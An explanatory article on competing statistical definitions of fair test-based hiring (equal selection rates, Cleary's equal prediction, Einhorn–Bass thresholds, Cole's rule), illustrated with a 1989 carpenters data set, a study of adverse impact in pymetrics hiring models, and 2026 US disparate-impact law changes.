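# Conditional statistical parity and the Thorndike and Cole definitions of fair selection

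## Hiring with an imperfect test: the terms and a real data set

In the theory of testing, fair selection is the problem of how an employer or college should choose among people from groups with different average scores when the test predicts later performance only roughly. Psychologists and, more recently, computer scientists have proposed conflicting definitions of fairness. In 1971 the psychologist Robert Thorndike proposed the constant ratio rule, under which each group receives places in proportion to the number of its members who would do the job well. Nancy Cole's conditional probability rule of 1973 gives everyone who would do the job well the same chance of selection, whatever their group. Conditional statistical parity, a later idea from machine learning, requires equal selection rates across groups among people who share the same legitimate characteristics, such as qualifications.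 The same hiring decision can satisfy one definition and violate another, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

### The law behind the question

The problem became pressing in the United States after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It allows professionally developed ability tests, as long as the employer does not design, intend or use them to discriminate. But a test can keep out most members of a group without anyone intending it. In 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which Congress had set up to promote compliance with Title VII, decided that the law also covered such cases, as "adverse impact". The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter of a 1989 report on employment testing, counts this among the agency's most influential decisions.

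In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" when the employer cannot show that they relate to job performance, even if the employer had good intentions. Duke Power had confined black employees at its Dan River power station in North Carolina to the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the departments where only whites worked. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began to require new employees who wanted to work outside the labour department to have satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests as well as a high school diploma. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of whites and 6% of blacks passed a battery that included the same two tests. Duke Power had never studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to the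 work, and employees who had met neither requirement continued to do the jobs satisfactorily. The Court also said that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified applicants because of their minority origins.

*Griggs* therefore made it matter both how often each group passes a test and how closely the test relates to the job. The Court gave no figure for how close that relation had to be, and it did not say what an employer owes each group when a test is only weakly related to the job.

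Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991 under its other name, disparate impact, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of the doctrine, including the agency's guidelines on selection procedures, is unconstitutional. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not change the statute or end private lawsuits. The Supreme Court is also due to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, and its decision could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

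Testing specialists had begun work on the gap before *Griggs* reached the Court. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) describes a burst of research between 1966 and 1976, in which psychologists formally defined fairness for groups, noticed that some of their definitions were incompatible, and began to doubt whether formulas could settle what was fair. Machine learning researchers repeated much of this work from about 2011 and arrived at several of the same formulas. The mathematics carries over because a test is a simple model. Its questions correspond to input features, and its score is usually a sum of the answers, sometimes weighted, as in a linear model.

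### Predictor, criterion and validity

The predictor, X, is the score that an employer uses to choose among applicants. The criterion, Y, is the measure of job performance that the predictor is meant to forecast. Duke Power had a predictor but no criterion, because nobody had compared its test scores with any record of job performance. Researchers had both for the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests that the U.S. Employment Service used to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. Over four decades, they had compared GATB scores with the job performance of tens of thousands of workers. The criterion in these studies was usually a supervisor's rating on a standard scale, as the National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* describes. Whether such ratings are trustworthy is itself disputed.

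Applicants who score at or above the test cutoff get the job, or at least a referral, and the others do not. A second cutoff, on the criterion, separates adequate from inadequate performance. An employer has to set some cutoff on the test in order to hire. The criterion cutoff is more of a convenience for analysts, since performance comes in degrees, but they need it to define and count "successful" applicants.

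Testing specialists express how well a predictor forecasts a criterion as a correlation, and they call that correlation the test's validity. To compute it, take each worker's test score and restate it as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, the standard deviation being a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Do the same for each worker's performance rating. Multiply the two numbers for each worker, and average the products over all workers:

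r = average of (zX × zY)

where zX and zY are the restated score and rating. If high scorers tend to earn high ratings and low scorers low ones, most of the products are positive and so is r. It runs from –1, a perfect inverse relation, through 0, no linear relation at all, to +1, where the points of a scatter diagram fall on a rising straight line.

Correlations for real tests are well below +1. The National Academies' *GATB Validities* reviews 755 studies of the battery. For its cognitive part, the average correlation was .25 in the older studies and .21 in the newer ones. Single studies ranged from below zero to above .7, and chance in small samples seems to have been the largest cause of that spread. After correcting for weaknesses in the research, the committee behind the 1989 report settled on an average validity of .30, with about nine in ten jobs falling between .20 and .40. The .30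 figure appears in *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, the chapter where the committee discussed fairness.

A correlation of .3 leaves a lot of room for error. If scores and performance both follow the bell curve, the best forecast for an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on the test is performance only 0.3 standard deviations above average. By the committee's figures, 62 of every 100 people at that score, the 84th percentile, would be better-than-average workers, as would 38 of every 100 at the 16th percentile. An employer who hires from the top of the list still gains, because the expected improvement in performance grows in proportion to the correlation, but also turns away many applicants who would have done well.

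### The four outcomes of a selection

A chart can show each applicant as a dot, with the test score along the bottom and job performance up the side. A vertical line marks the test cutoff and a horizontal line marks the criterion cutoff. The two lines divide the applicants into four groups. Machine learning uses the same four categories, with a model's positive prediction in place of a pass, and its names for them are in brackets.

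| | Not selected | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| **Successful** | False rejection (false negative, FN) | Correct selection (true positive, TP) |
| **Unsuccessful** | Correct rejection (true negative, TN) | False acceptance (false positive, FP) |

"Successful" here describes how a person would perform if hired, so it applies to rejected applicants too. With a perfect test and matching cutoffs, the two error cells would be empty, but a real test leaves people in both. Raising the test cutoff means hiring fewer people who would be unsuccessful but rejecting more who would have succeeded, and lowering it does the reverse. A false acceptance harms the employer, who sees the poor performance, while a false rejection harms the applicant and usually goes undetected because people who aren't hired never get a performance rating.

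Two rates come straight from the table. Write N for the number of applicants in a group:

selection rate = (TP + FP) / N

success rate = (TP + FN) / N

The selection rate is the share of the group that the employer hires. The success rate is the share that would perform adequately if hired. Correct selections count towards both rates, so the rates are equal exactly when the group has as many false acceptances as false rejections.

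### The carpenters

The National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), the report these chapters come from, contains a small data set that fills in the four cells for two groups. Its committee was reviewing the Employment Service's practice of scoring applicants against others of their own race or ethnic group, and went on to recommend that some such adjustment continue. To illustrate the issue, the committee used a GATB validity study of 136 carpenters, 91 of them white and 45 black, who had all taken the test and been rated by a supervisor. The committee classified each carpenter as passing or failing the test and as a good or poor performer.

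| | White, failed | White, passed | White, all | Black, failed | Black, passed | Black, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 11 | 60 | 71 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| **Poor** | 11 | 9 | 20 | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| **All** | 22 | 69 | 91 | 32 | 13 | 45 |

Passing the test counts as selection, and a good rating counts as success. Among white carpenters, the success rate is 71 out of 91 (78%) and the selection rate is 69 out of 91 (76%). Among black carpenters, the success rate is 16 out of 45 (36%) and the selection rate is 13 out of 45 (29%).

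The people in this data set already worked as carpenters when they took the test, which is the only reason there are job ratings for those who failed it. Researchers call this a concurrent study. A predictive study tests people at the time of hiring and follows them afterwards. That is closer in principle to the employer's situation, but few employers hire everyone regardless of score, so it too lacks ratings for people who were rejected. The National Academies found no consistent difference in validity between the two designs. Still, a workforce has already been through some selection, so the share of good performers among applicants could be quite different from the share among working carpenters, and the gap between black and white applicants could be wider or narrower than the one here.

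The National Academies acknowledge that the cutoffs were arbitrary. No employer had set the pass mark, and no one had established that a carpenter rated just below the other cutoff did unacceptable work. Moving either cutoff would change the percentages. The numbers are also small, so one more or one fewer black carpenter passing would change that group's selection rate by more than two percentage points. The table is therefore poor evidence about carpenters in general or about the GATB, but it is useful as a worked example with real people, in which the groups differ in both test results and ratings and the test misclassifies some people in each group.

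### Three questions for one table

To judge from these counts whether the test treats the two groups fairly, one has to decide whom to divide by.

The selection rate is the share of everyone in a group who passes the test. It is 76% for the 91 white carpenters and 29% for the 45 black carpenters. The calculation does not use job performance.

An employer naturally wants to know how well those who pass the test perform. The denominator shrinks to the 69 white and 13 black carpenters at or above the cutoff, and the calculation looks at how many of them are good and how many are poor. It leaves out carpenters who failed the test, including those whom supervisors rated highly.

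Another measure is the proportion of capable workers who pass the test, which here means the proportion of the 71 white and 16 black carpenters with good ratings who passed. This is the measure an able applicant has the most reason to care about. It is also the hardest for an employer to calculate from its own records, since it requires knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed.

If the test had agreed with the supervisors about every carpenter, the last two questions would have had the same answer for both groups, because everyone who passed would have been good and everyone good would have passed. Only the selection rates would have differed, at 78% and 36%, matching the success rates. The test's errors make the answers to those two questions differ between the groups, and in this table the differences lead to opposite conclusions about which group the test treats unfairly.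 When the National Academies committee sorted the carpenters by test result and compared their performance, it concluded that the test overpredicted the performance of black carpenters and was unfair to white ones. When it sorted the same 136 people by performance and compared their test results, it concluded that the test was biased against black carpenters.

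## Equal selection rates: adverse impact and demographic parity

Selection rates are the easiest of these figures to calculate, and employment law starts with them. The impact ratio is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's:

impact ratio = lower selection rate / higher selection rate

Among the carpenters, 28.9% of the black group and 75.8% of the white group passed the test, so the impact ratio is 0.38. The test battery mentioned in *Griggs*, which 6% of blacks and 58% of whites passed, has an impact ratio of 0.10.

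Machine learning researchers take the same two rates and ask whether they are equal. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when

P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B)

where P(selected | group A) is the probability that a member of group A is selected, which is simply that group's selection rate. Demographic parity therefore means an impact ratio of exactly 1. Lawyers tolerate some shortfall from 1 and computer scientists often do too, but both are comparing the same two numbers, and job performance appears in neither formula.

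The impact ratio can be misleading when nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails. If 98% of one group and 96% of another pass, the ratio is 0.98, although the second group fails twice as often. If the pass rates are 2% and 1%, the ratio is 0.5, although the failure rates are almost identical. The carpenters look unequal whether we compare pass rates or failure rates, since 71% of the black group and 24% of the white group failed.

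The ratio also depends on how high the employer sets the cutoff. Suppose two groups' test scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and their averages are one standard deviation apart. If the cutoff is two standard deviations below the higher group's average, 98% of that group and 84% of the other pass, for a ratio of 0.86. With the same test and applicants, the ratio falls to 0.32 if the cutoff is at the higher group's average, and to 0.14 if it is one standard deviation above that average.

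### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

*Griggs* left open how large a gap in pass rates has to be before an employer must justify a test. In 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice gave a working figure in their joint Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the four-fifths rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) reproduces, the agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must validate it with evidence that it relates to the job.

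Four-fifths of the white carpenters' pass rate is 61%. For the black carpenters to reach that rate, 28 of the 45 would have had to pass, but only 13 did. Demographic parity would have required 34 to pass.

The ratio alone is unreliable in small groups. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the impact ratio is 0.6, but one or two different decisions would have erased the gap. The guidelines allow for this: a large difference may not count if it rests on small numbers, and a difference smaller than the rule's threshold may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The usual check is a z-test:

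z = (s₁ – s₂) / √[p(1 – p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the higher and lower selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same probability of selection. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about one time in twenty.

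For the ten men and ten women, z is 0.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With the same rates and a thousand applicants in each group, z is 9.1. For the carpenters, z is 5.3, which makes chance a very poor explanation even in a sample of 136. In a very large sample, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If 100,000 people in each group apply and the rates are 50% and 49%, z is about 4.5, but the ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the difference substantial. Analysts therefore often require both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant z, though neither shows why the gap exists.

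### Why leave job performance out?

An impact ratio needs only four counts, the number of applicants and the number selected in each of two groups. The employer has those counts as soon as it finishes hiring, while performance records take months or years to build up. If an employer had to justify a test only after someone had measured performance, it could avoid doing so by never measuring performance, and Duke Power never measured it.

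Biased ratings also cannot distort the ratio of selection rates. If prejudiced supervisors had marked down eight capable black carpenters among the 24 who failed the test and got poor ratings, the black group's true success rate would be 24 out of 45 (53%) instead of 36%. Any measure of fairness that used the ratings would then be wrong, but the selection rates would still be 76% and 29%.

The ratio falls whatever the reason for the exclusion, whether the test has nothing to do with the job or measures a real skill that one group had less opportunity to learn. The result is the same for a person trying to get work, and a measure that explained away part of the gap at the outset could hide the part that most needs explaining. Measures that compare only qualified applicants have this weakness because someone first has to decide what counts as a qualification, and Duke Power would have counted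 a high school diploma.

The impact ratio leaves out people who never apply because they expect to be rejected, since the denominator of a selection rate includes only applicants. An employer with a bad enough reputation could discourage people from applying and still have a perfect impact ratio.

### Careful selection in one group, careless in the other

The standard objection is that an employer can equalise selection rates while treating the groups very differently. Suppose an employer selects the 69 white carpenters who passed the test and 34 of the 45 black carpenters at random. Both selection rates are 76%, so demographic parity holds. But 60 of the 69 white carpenters (87%) are good at the job, against an expected 12 of the 34 black carpenters (36%). About four of the 16 good black carpenters are rejected by chance while less able carpenters are selected.

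*Fairness Through Awareness* (Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, 2012) describes how an employer that wants to stop hiring from a group could meet the parity requirement by deliberately choosing unqualified members of it, then point to their poor performance as proof that hiring from the group is pointless. An employer can also choose unqualified members without malice, for instance when it knows how to judge applicants from familiar schools and guesses about the rest.

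Demographic parity can also rule out a test that makes no mistakes. A test whose results matched the supervisors' ratings for every carpenter would have an impact ratio of 0.46, well below four-fifths. People who trust the ratings will see this as a decisive flaw in the measure, while those who don't will see it as a reason to look into the ratings.

Defenders of the ratio reply that it was meant to trigger scrutiny, not to define fairness fully. An employer with a low ratio has to explain its selections, and a test that predicts performance should pass the inquiry. This reply works well for the error-free test, which would prompt an inquiry and pass it. It works less well for Dwork's case, because an employer that selects carelessly from one group can still have a good ratio, and then no inquiry starts.

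The reply also depends on employers waiting for an inquiry, but inquiries are expensive, and an employer can avoid one by managing its selection rates directly. Adjusting test scores by race to do this has been illegal since 1991, but an employer could still drop a useful test because of its results. Critics of disparate-impact law emphasize that incentive.

### The ratio applied to hiring algorithms

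*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows what researchers can learn from the ratio without performance data. The study uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games intended to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job from those of random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5. On average it recommends 58% of a position's applicants. Employers make the final decision, but with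 about 2,400 applications per position, they are unlikely to look at applicants who weren't recommended.

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the applications and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data. They then calculated the ratio separately for each position with at least 30 applicants who reported their race, and counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant.

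| Group | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to the white rate | Positions tested | With adverse impact | With adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| **Hispanic** | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| **Asian** | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| **Black** | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

The last column corrects for the false alarms that hundreds of significance tests will produce. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. For black applicants, this reduces the number of flagged positions from 136 to 82. The uncorrected count still matters in practice because a regulator investigating a single employer has no reason to correct for tests on all the others.

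The flagged positions received 26% of all applications from black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. These gaps arose even though the models used only game results and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before use.

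Pooling hid the gaps because a disadvantage in one job can cancel an advantage in another. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, an algorithm recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, and so may show equal rates overall. Grouping the positions by type of occupation still hid most of the gaps. The ratios for whole occupational groups fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures rest on ten positions or fewer. This matters for New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which regulates hiring algorithms, because the official example of how to calculate impact ratios for the required audits appears to pool data from several employers.

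The group ratio also doesn't show whether the same individuals are rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied to ten positions, pymetrics recommended 4% for none of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies, the rate of rejection everywhere was about what chance predicted. The pymetrics applicants were employable by the models' own standards. When the researchers had 495 models score 939 of them, each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models.

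Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, which limits how far the main result can be trusted. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact, because they had to leave out applicants who didn't report their race and many small positions. They surely undercounted the number of people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low if people who report their race do better or worse at the games than people who don't. The data also come from one vendor with an unusual method and end in 2022, so they are weak evidence about software that reads CVs.

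The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so they can't tell whether any of the flagged models was justified, or whether a less exclusionary one would have served the employer as well. They didn't need to answer either question to find adverse impact. They identified 82 positions where an employer would have to justify its model to black applicants, which they could not have done with a measure that required job performance ratings.

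### What US law requires in late 2026

American law has long used the ratio in roughly this way, as the start of an argument. The federal government is now withdrawing much of the guidance around it, but that guidance is separate from the law itself. Title VII is a statute that only Congress can amend, and the Uniform Guidelines are agencies' account of how to comply with it. The four-fifths rule appears in the guidelines, while Title VII sets no percentage.

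Since 1991 the statute has set out a three-step test. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, proposed a much narrower reading of each step.

| | Title VII | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Disparity** | The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. | They must show from the outset that this practice, and not some outside factor, caused the gap. |
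| **Justification** | The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. | Tests are presumed to be job related. The employer need only show a reasonable way of serving a valid purpose. |
| **Alternative** | The person complaining can still win if the employer refuses an alternative practice with less impact. | The alternative must work equally well, with cost and other burdens taken into account. |

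In its opinion of 9 June, the Office objects on constitutional grounds that the EEOC's guidelines allow liability for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others and the department feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal discrimination, since the department had no strong basis for expecting to lose such a claim. In the Office's view, unequal results should serve only as evidence that an employer may have discriminated on purpose.

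The Office also objects to the burden of validation. The guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares test scores with job performance. The Office argues that almost every hiring practice has some adverse impact on some group, so nearly every employer has to start thinking about race.

A group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argued that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination. Since 1964 it has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They said the Office had given no evidence that the law pressures employers into making decisions based on race, and had relied on an opinion by Justice Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They also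 described disparate-impact law as one of the few legal safeguards that make employers check automated hiring systems for unjustified barriers.

The Office's presumption that tests are job related is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Its opinion lists aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements among the practices that deserve the presumption, but the Court rejected both in that case. The Office answers that Duke Power's history of segregation and the timing of its new tests created a serious risk that the company was discriminating on purpose. That may be true, but the lower courts had found no such intent, and the Court ruled against the company anyway, reasoning that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and not just the motives for them.

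The Office's opinion does not bind the courts, as Husch Blackwell point out, but federal agencies have acted on it. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

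The EEOC plans to go further and rescind the guidelines' interpretive rules, which tell employers how to validate a procedure. The final rule is planned for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The White House was reviewing the rescission in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. News searches up to early December found no final rule. A final rule would not cover other agencies' use of the guidelines. The Labor Department has its own copy, which was still in force in mid-June according to the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (2026).

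For a private employer, the immediate effect is mostly on who might bring a case. A 2025 executive order had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact in their civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII, and states and cities can enforce their own laws. Rescission could make some employers' position harder. The National Law Review explains that the statute would still require employers to justify a test with an adverse impact, but they would lose the officially approved method of doing so. Courts might also keep using the guidelines' validation principles.

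The EEOC's record-keeping plans may matter more for the ratio itself. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the EEO-1 report, in which companies with at least 100 employees give their headcount by job category, sex and race. That report covers employees, not applicants, so nobody can calculate selection rates from it. A separate item on the agency's agenda would remove the guidelines' requirement to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. A rejected applicant would still have to prove a disparity under Title VII, but if the employer stopped keeping these records, there might be no applicant counts by group to calculate it from.

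## Equal prediction: the Cleary and Einhorn–Bass standards

A test can have a poor impact ratio even when the same score predicts the same performance regardless of who earns it. In the 1960s, psychologists made equal prediction their standard of fairness. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the standard its usual form. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) defines a test as biased for members of a group if it makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for them. Cleary published the definition in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* in 1968.

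A test can be wrong about individuals without being biased. A test with a validity of .3 is wrong about nearly everyone to some degree, but overestimates and underestimates can cancel out within a group. The test overpredicts a group's performance if its members do worse on average than their scores predict, and underpredicts it if they do better. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote Cleary as saying that the word "unfair" fits best when the prediction is too low.

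Cleary compared the SAT scores of black and white students with their grades at three integrated colleges. At the two eastern colleges, the relation between scores and grades did not differ significantly by race. At the third, in the Southwest, the test overpredicted black students' grades, so the only bias in the study favoured them.

### One regression line or two

A regression line gives the average performance to expect at each test score:

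predicted Y = a + bX

The intercept, a, sets the height of the line. The slope, b, is the rise in predicted performance for each extra point on the test. If scores and performance are both measured in standard deviations, the slope equals the correlation r. A test meets Cleary's standard when one line fits every group.

Cole's *Bias in Selection* gives examples in which 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. In one, the minority average is one standard deviation lower on the test and half a standard deviation lower on performance, and the correlation between the two measures is .5 in both groups. The test scores predict this difference in performance, so both groups share one regression line and the test is unbiased by Cleary's standard. Taking the 100 highest scorers selects 4.5% of the minority applicants and 23.9% of the majority applicants.

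Suppose instead that the two groups perform equally well despite the gap in scores. The minority's line is then parallel to the majority's but half a standard deviation higher, so the majority's line underpredicts minority performance at every score. An employer who ranks applicants by the performance their own group's line predicts will set the minority's cutoff one standard deviation lower and select 20% of each group. A single cutoff would again have selected 4.5% of the minority and 23.9% of the majority. The impact ratio would be 0.19 in both examples, so performance data are needed to tell that the test is biased in this one.

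When the lines are parallel, a short formula gives the size of the error from applying the higher-scoring group's line to everyone:

overprediction of the lower-scoring group = d_Y – r × d_X

Here d_X is the gap between the groups' average test scores and d_Y is the gap in their average performance, both in standard deviations. In Cole's two examples, the results are 0.5 – 0.5 = 0 and 0 – 0.5 = –0.5, where the minus sign means underprediction.

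If the slopes differ, the error changes with the score. The lines may cross, so that a shared line underpredicts a group's low scorers and overpredicts its high scorers. The test is less informative about a group with a flatter line, because an extra point makes less difference to expected performance.

### One risk threshold for everyone

Robert Guion, a psychologist who studied employment, had proposed a similar idea in 1966, but in terms of individuals. By his definition, an employer discriminates unfairly if people "with equal probabilities of success on the job" have unequal probabilities of being hired. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Guion saw a difficulty with this definition. An employer can observe whether someone succeeds, but must use a model to estimate the probability that they will.

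In 1971 Einhorn and Bass turned this principle into a procedure. The employer decides on the lowest chance of success it will accept, say 70%, and sets each group's cutoff at the score where its members have that chance:

P(Y ≥ y* | X = x, group) = 70%

where y* is the criterion cutoff and x is the group's own test cutoff. The employer then bears the same risk on the last person it accepts from each group. Cole calls this the employer's model because employers can choose how much risk to take, which makes the procedure especially advantageous to them.

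To find the cutoff, the employer also has to know how widely performance scatters around the regression line. The typical distance is the standard error of estimate:

standard error = σ_Y × √(1 – r²)

where σ_Y is the standard deviation of performance. If performance follows a bell curve around the line, an applicant has a 70% chance of success when their predicted performance is 0.52 standard errors above the criterion cutoff.

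Suppose two groups have the same average and spread on both test scores and performance. Success means performing at or above average, so half of each group would succeed. The test has a validity of .5 in one group and .3 in the other.

| | Better-predicted group | Worse-predicted group |
|---|---|---|
| **Validity** | .5 | .3 |
| **Success rate** | 50% | 50% |
| **Predicted performance needed for a 70% chance** | 0.45 | 0.50 |
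| **Test cutoff** | 0.91 | 1.67 |
| **Selection rate** | 18% | 5% |

The middle rows are in standard deviations above the average. The wider scatter in the worse-predicted group slightly raises the predicted performance its members need. Most of the difference in cutoffs comes from that group's flatter line, because scores must rise much more to increase the prediction by the same amount. As a result, few of its members reach the cutoff, even though they are as good at the job on average as members of the other group.

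The disadvantage depends on how selective the employer is. If the employer required only a 40% chance of success, the cutoffs would be 0.44 standard deviations below average for the better-predicted group and 0.81 below for the other, and the worse-predicted group would have the higher selection rate, 79% against 67%. When a test predicts poorly, everyone's estimated chance of success is close to their group's average, which helps them if the employer requires a lower chance than that and hurts them if it requires a higher one. Employers usually require a higher one when places are scarce. In one of Cole's examples, where the minority's regression line is both flatter and lower, the procedure selects no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them could do the job. Cole thought it wrong to penalise applicants for an employer's failure to find a good predictor, and she proposed her conditional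 probability rule in response.

### The carpenters, sorted by test result

The carpenters' table has only pass and fail, so the nearest equivalent to equal prediction is to compare the share of good performers among people with the same result. Among those who passed, this share is the test's precision:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| **Good, among those who passed** | 60 of 69 (87%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
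| **Good, among those who failed** | 11 of 22 (50%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |

White carpenters outperformed black carpenters with the same result, whether passed or failed. A black carpenter who passed was only slightly more likely to be good than a white carpenter who failed. An employer who treated every pass the same would expect too much of the black carpenters who passed and too little of the white ones. By this standard, the test favours black carpenters, even though only 29% of them passed. Equal treatment would require a higher pass mark for them.

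Equal precision, which machine learning researchers call predictive parity, is not quite what Cleary or Einhorn and Bass asked for. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace it to Robert Linn, who described it in 1973 without recommending it. It is easy to confuse with the Einhorn–Bass standard. *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness* (Lewis, 1979), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, attributes equal precision to Einhorn and Bass.

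Precision is the success rate among everyone selected, while Einhorn and Bass's rule concerns the chance of success at the cutoff. In Cole's example with a single regression line for both groups, applicants at the cutoff have a 66% chance of success. But about 76% of the selected majority applicants would succeed, compared with 74% of the selected minority applicants, because a larger share of the latter scored just above the cutoff. A test that is unbiased by Cleary's definition can therefore have unequal precision across groups.

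Some of the gap between the carpenters could have arisen in this way, but the table has no individual scores to check this. The numbers are also small. The z-test gives 2.2 for those who passed and 1.9 for those who failed, either side of the usual 1.96 threshold. If supervisors had given good ratings to two more of the 13 black carpenters who passed, the precision for that group would have been 77%.

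### Why it became the professional default

The moral case for equal prediction is that people with the same evidence of ability should get the same treatment. If two applicants are equally likely to succeed, the employer has no reason to prefer one of them because of race. If a rule selects an applicant with a 50% chance of success over one with a 60% chance, the second applicant loses the job for the sake of a group average.

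The practical argument for a single risk threshold is that no other way of using the same information yields better expected performance. Suppose an employer has accepted someone with a 50% chance of success and rejected someone with a 60% chance. Swapping them raises the expected number of successful workers. The employer can keep making such swaps until everyone selected has at least as good a chance as everyone rejected, which is the result a single threshold produces.

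The standard is also convenient for people who make and study tests. If the regression line is straight over the whole range of scores, an employer can estimate it from the workers it hired, without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. Cleary's version needs no cutoff between success and failure. It also makes bias a property of the test rather than of how an employer uses it, which suits a publisher that can't know in advance how many places its customers will have to fill.

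In 1989 the National Academies called Cleary's definition the classical one and the most widely accepted among testing specialists, at least as a minimum requirement. These specialists use "test bias" to mean differential prediction, that is, different regression lines for different groups, while the public more often means a difference in average scores. The Uniform Guidelines use language similar to the specialists'. Lewis quotes them as defining unfairness by whether members of a group "perform better or poorer on the job than their scores" would indicate, compared with other groups.

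The moral case is strongest when one regression line fits everyone. When the lines differ, people with the same score have different expected performance depending on their group. An employer that takes group membership into account must treat identical scores differently by race, which US law has not allowed since 1991. An employer that ignores it will knowingly overpredict one group's performance or underpredict the other's. According to Aguinis and Smith (2007), in *Understanding the Impact of Test Validity and Bias on Selection Errors*, an employer using a shared line accepts some members of an overpredicted group whom it would have rejected on that group's own line, and rejects some members of an underpredicted group whom it would have accepted on theirs.

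### The evidence on overprediction

To test for differential prediction, researchers fit an equation that lets the groups have different lines:

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG

where G is 0 for members of one group and 1 for the other. If b₂ differs from zero, the lines have different intercepts, and if b₃ does, they have different slopes.

For decades, studies of cognitive tests produced consistent results. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology concluded in 2003 that slopes rarely differ between white Americans and black or Hispanic Americans, and that when intercepts differ, the test usually overpredicts minority performance. Researchers reached similar conclusions in the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa. The GATB fits this pattern only partly. The National Academies found that a single prediction line for black and white workers overpredicted black workers' performance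 slightly at low scores and somewhat more at high ones, and that scores correlated less well with ratings for black workers. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that studies larger than Cleary's also found that the SAT overpredicted black students' grades, but add that the SAT may be biased and the grades may be more biased still.

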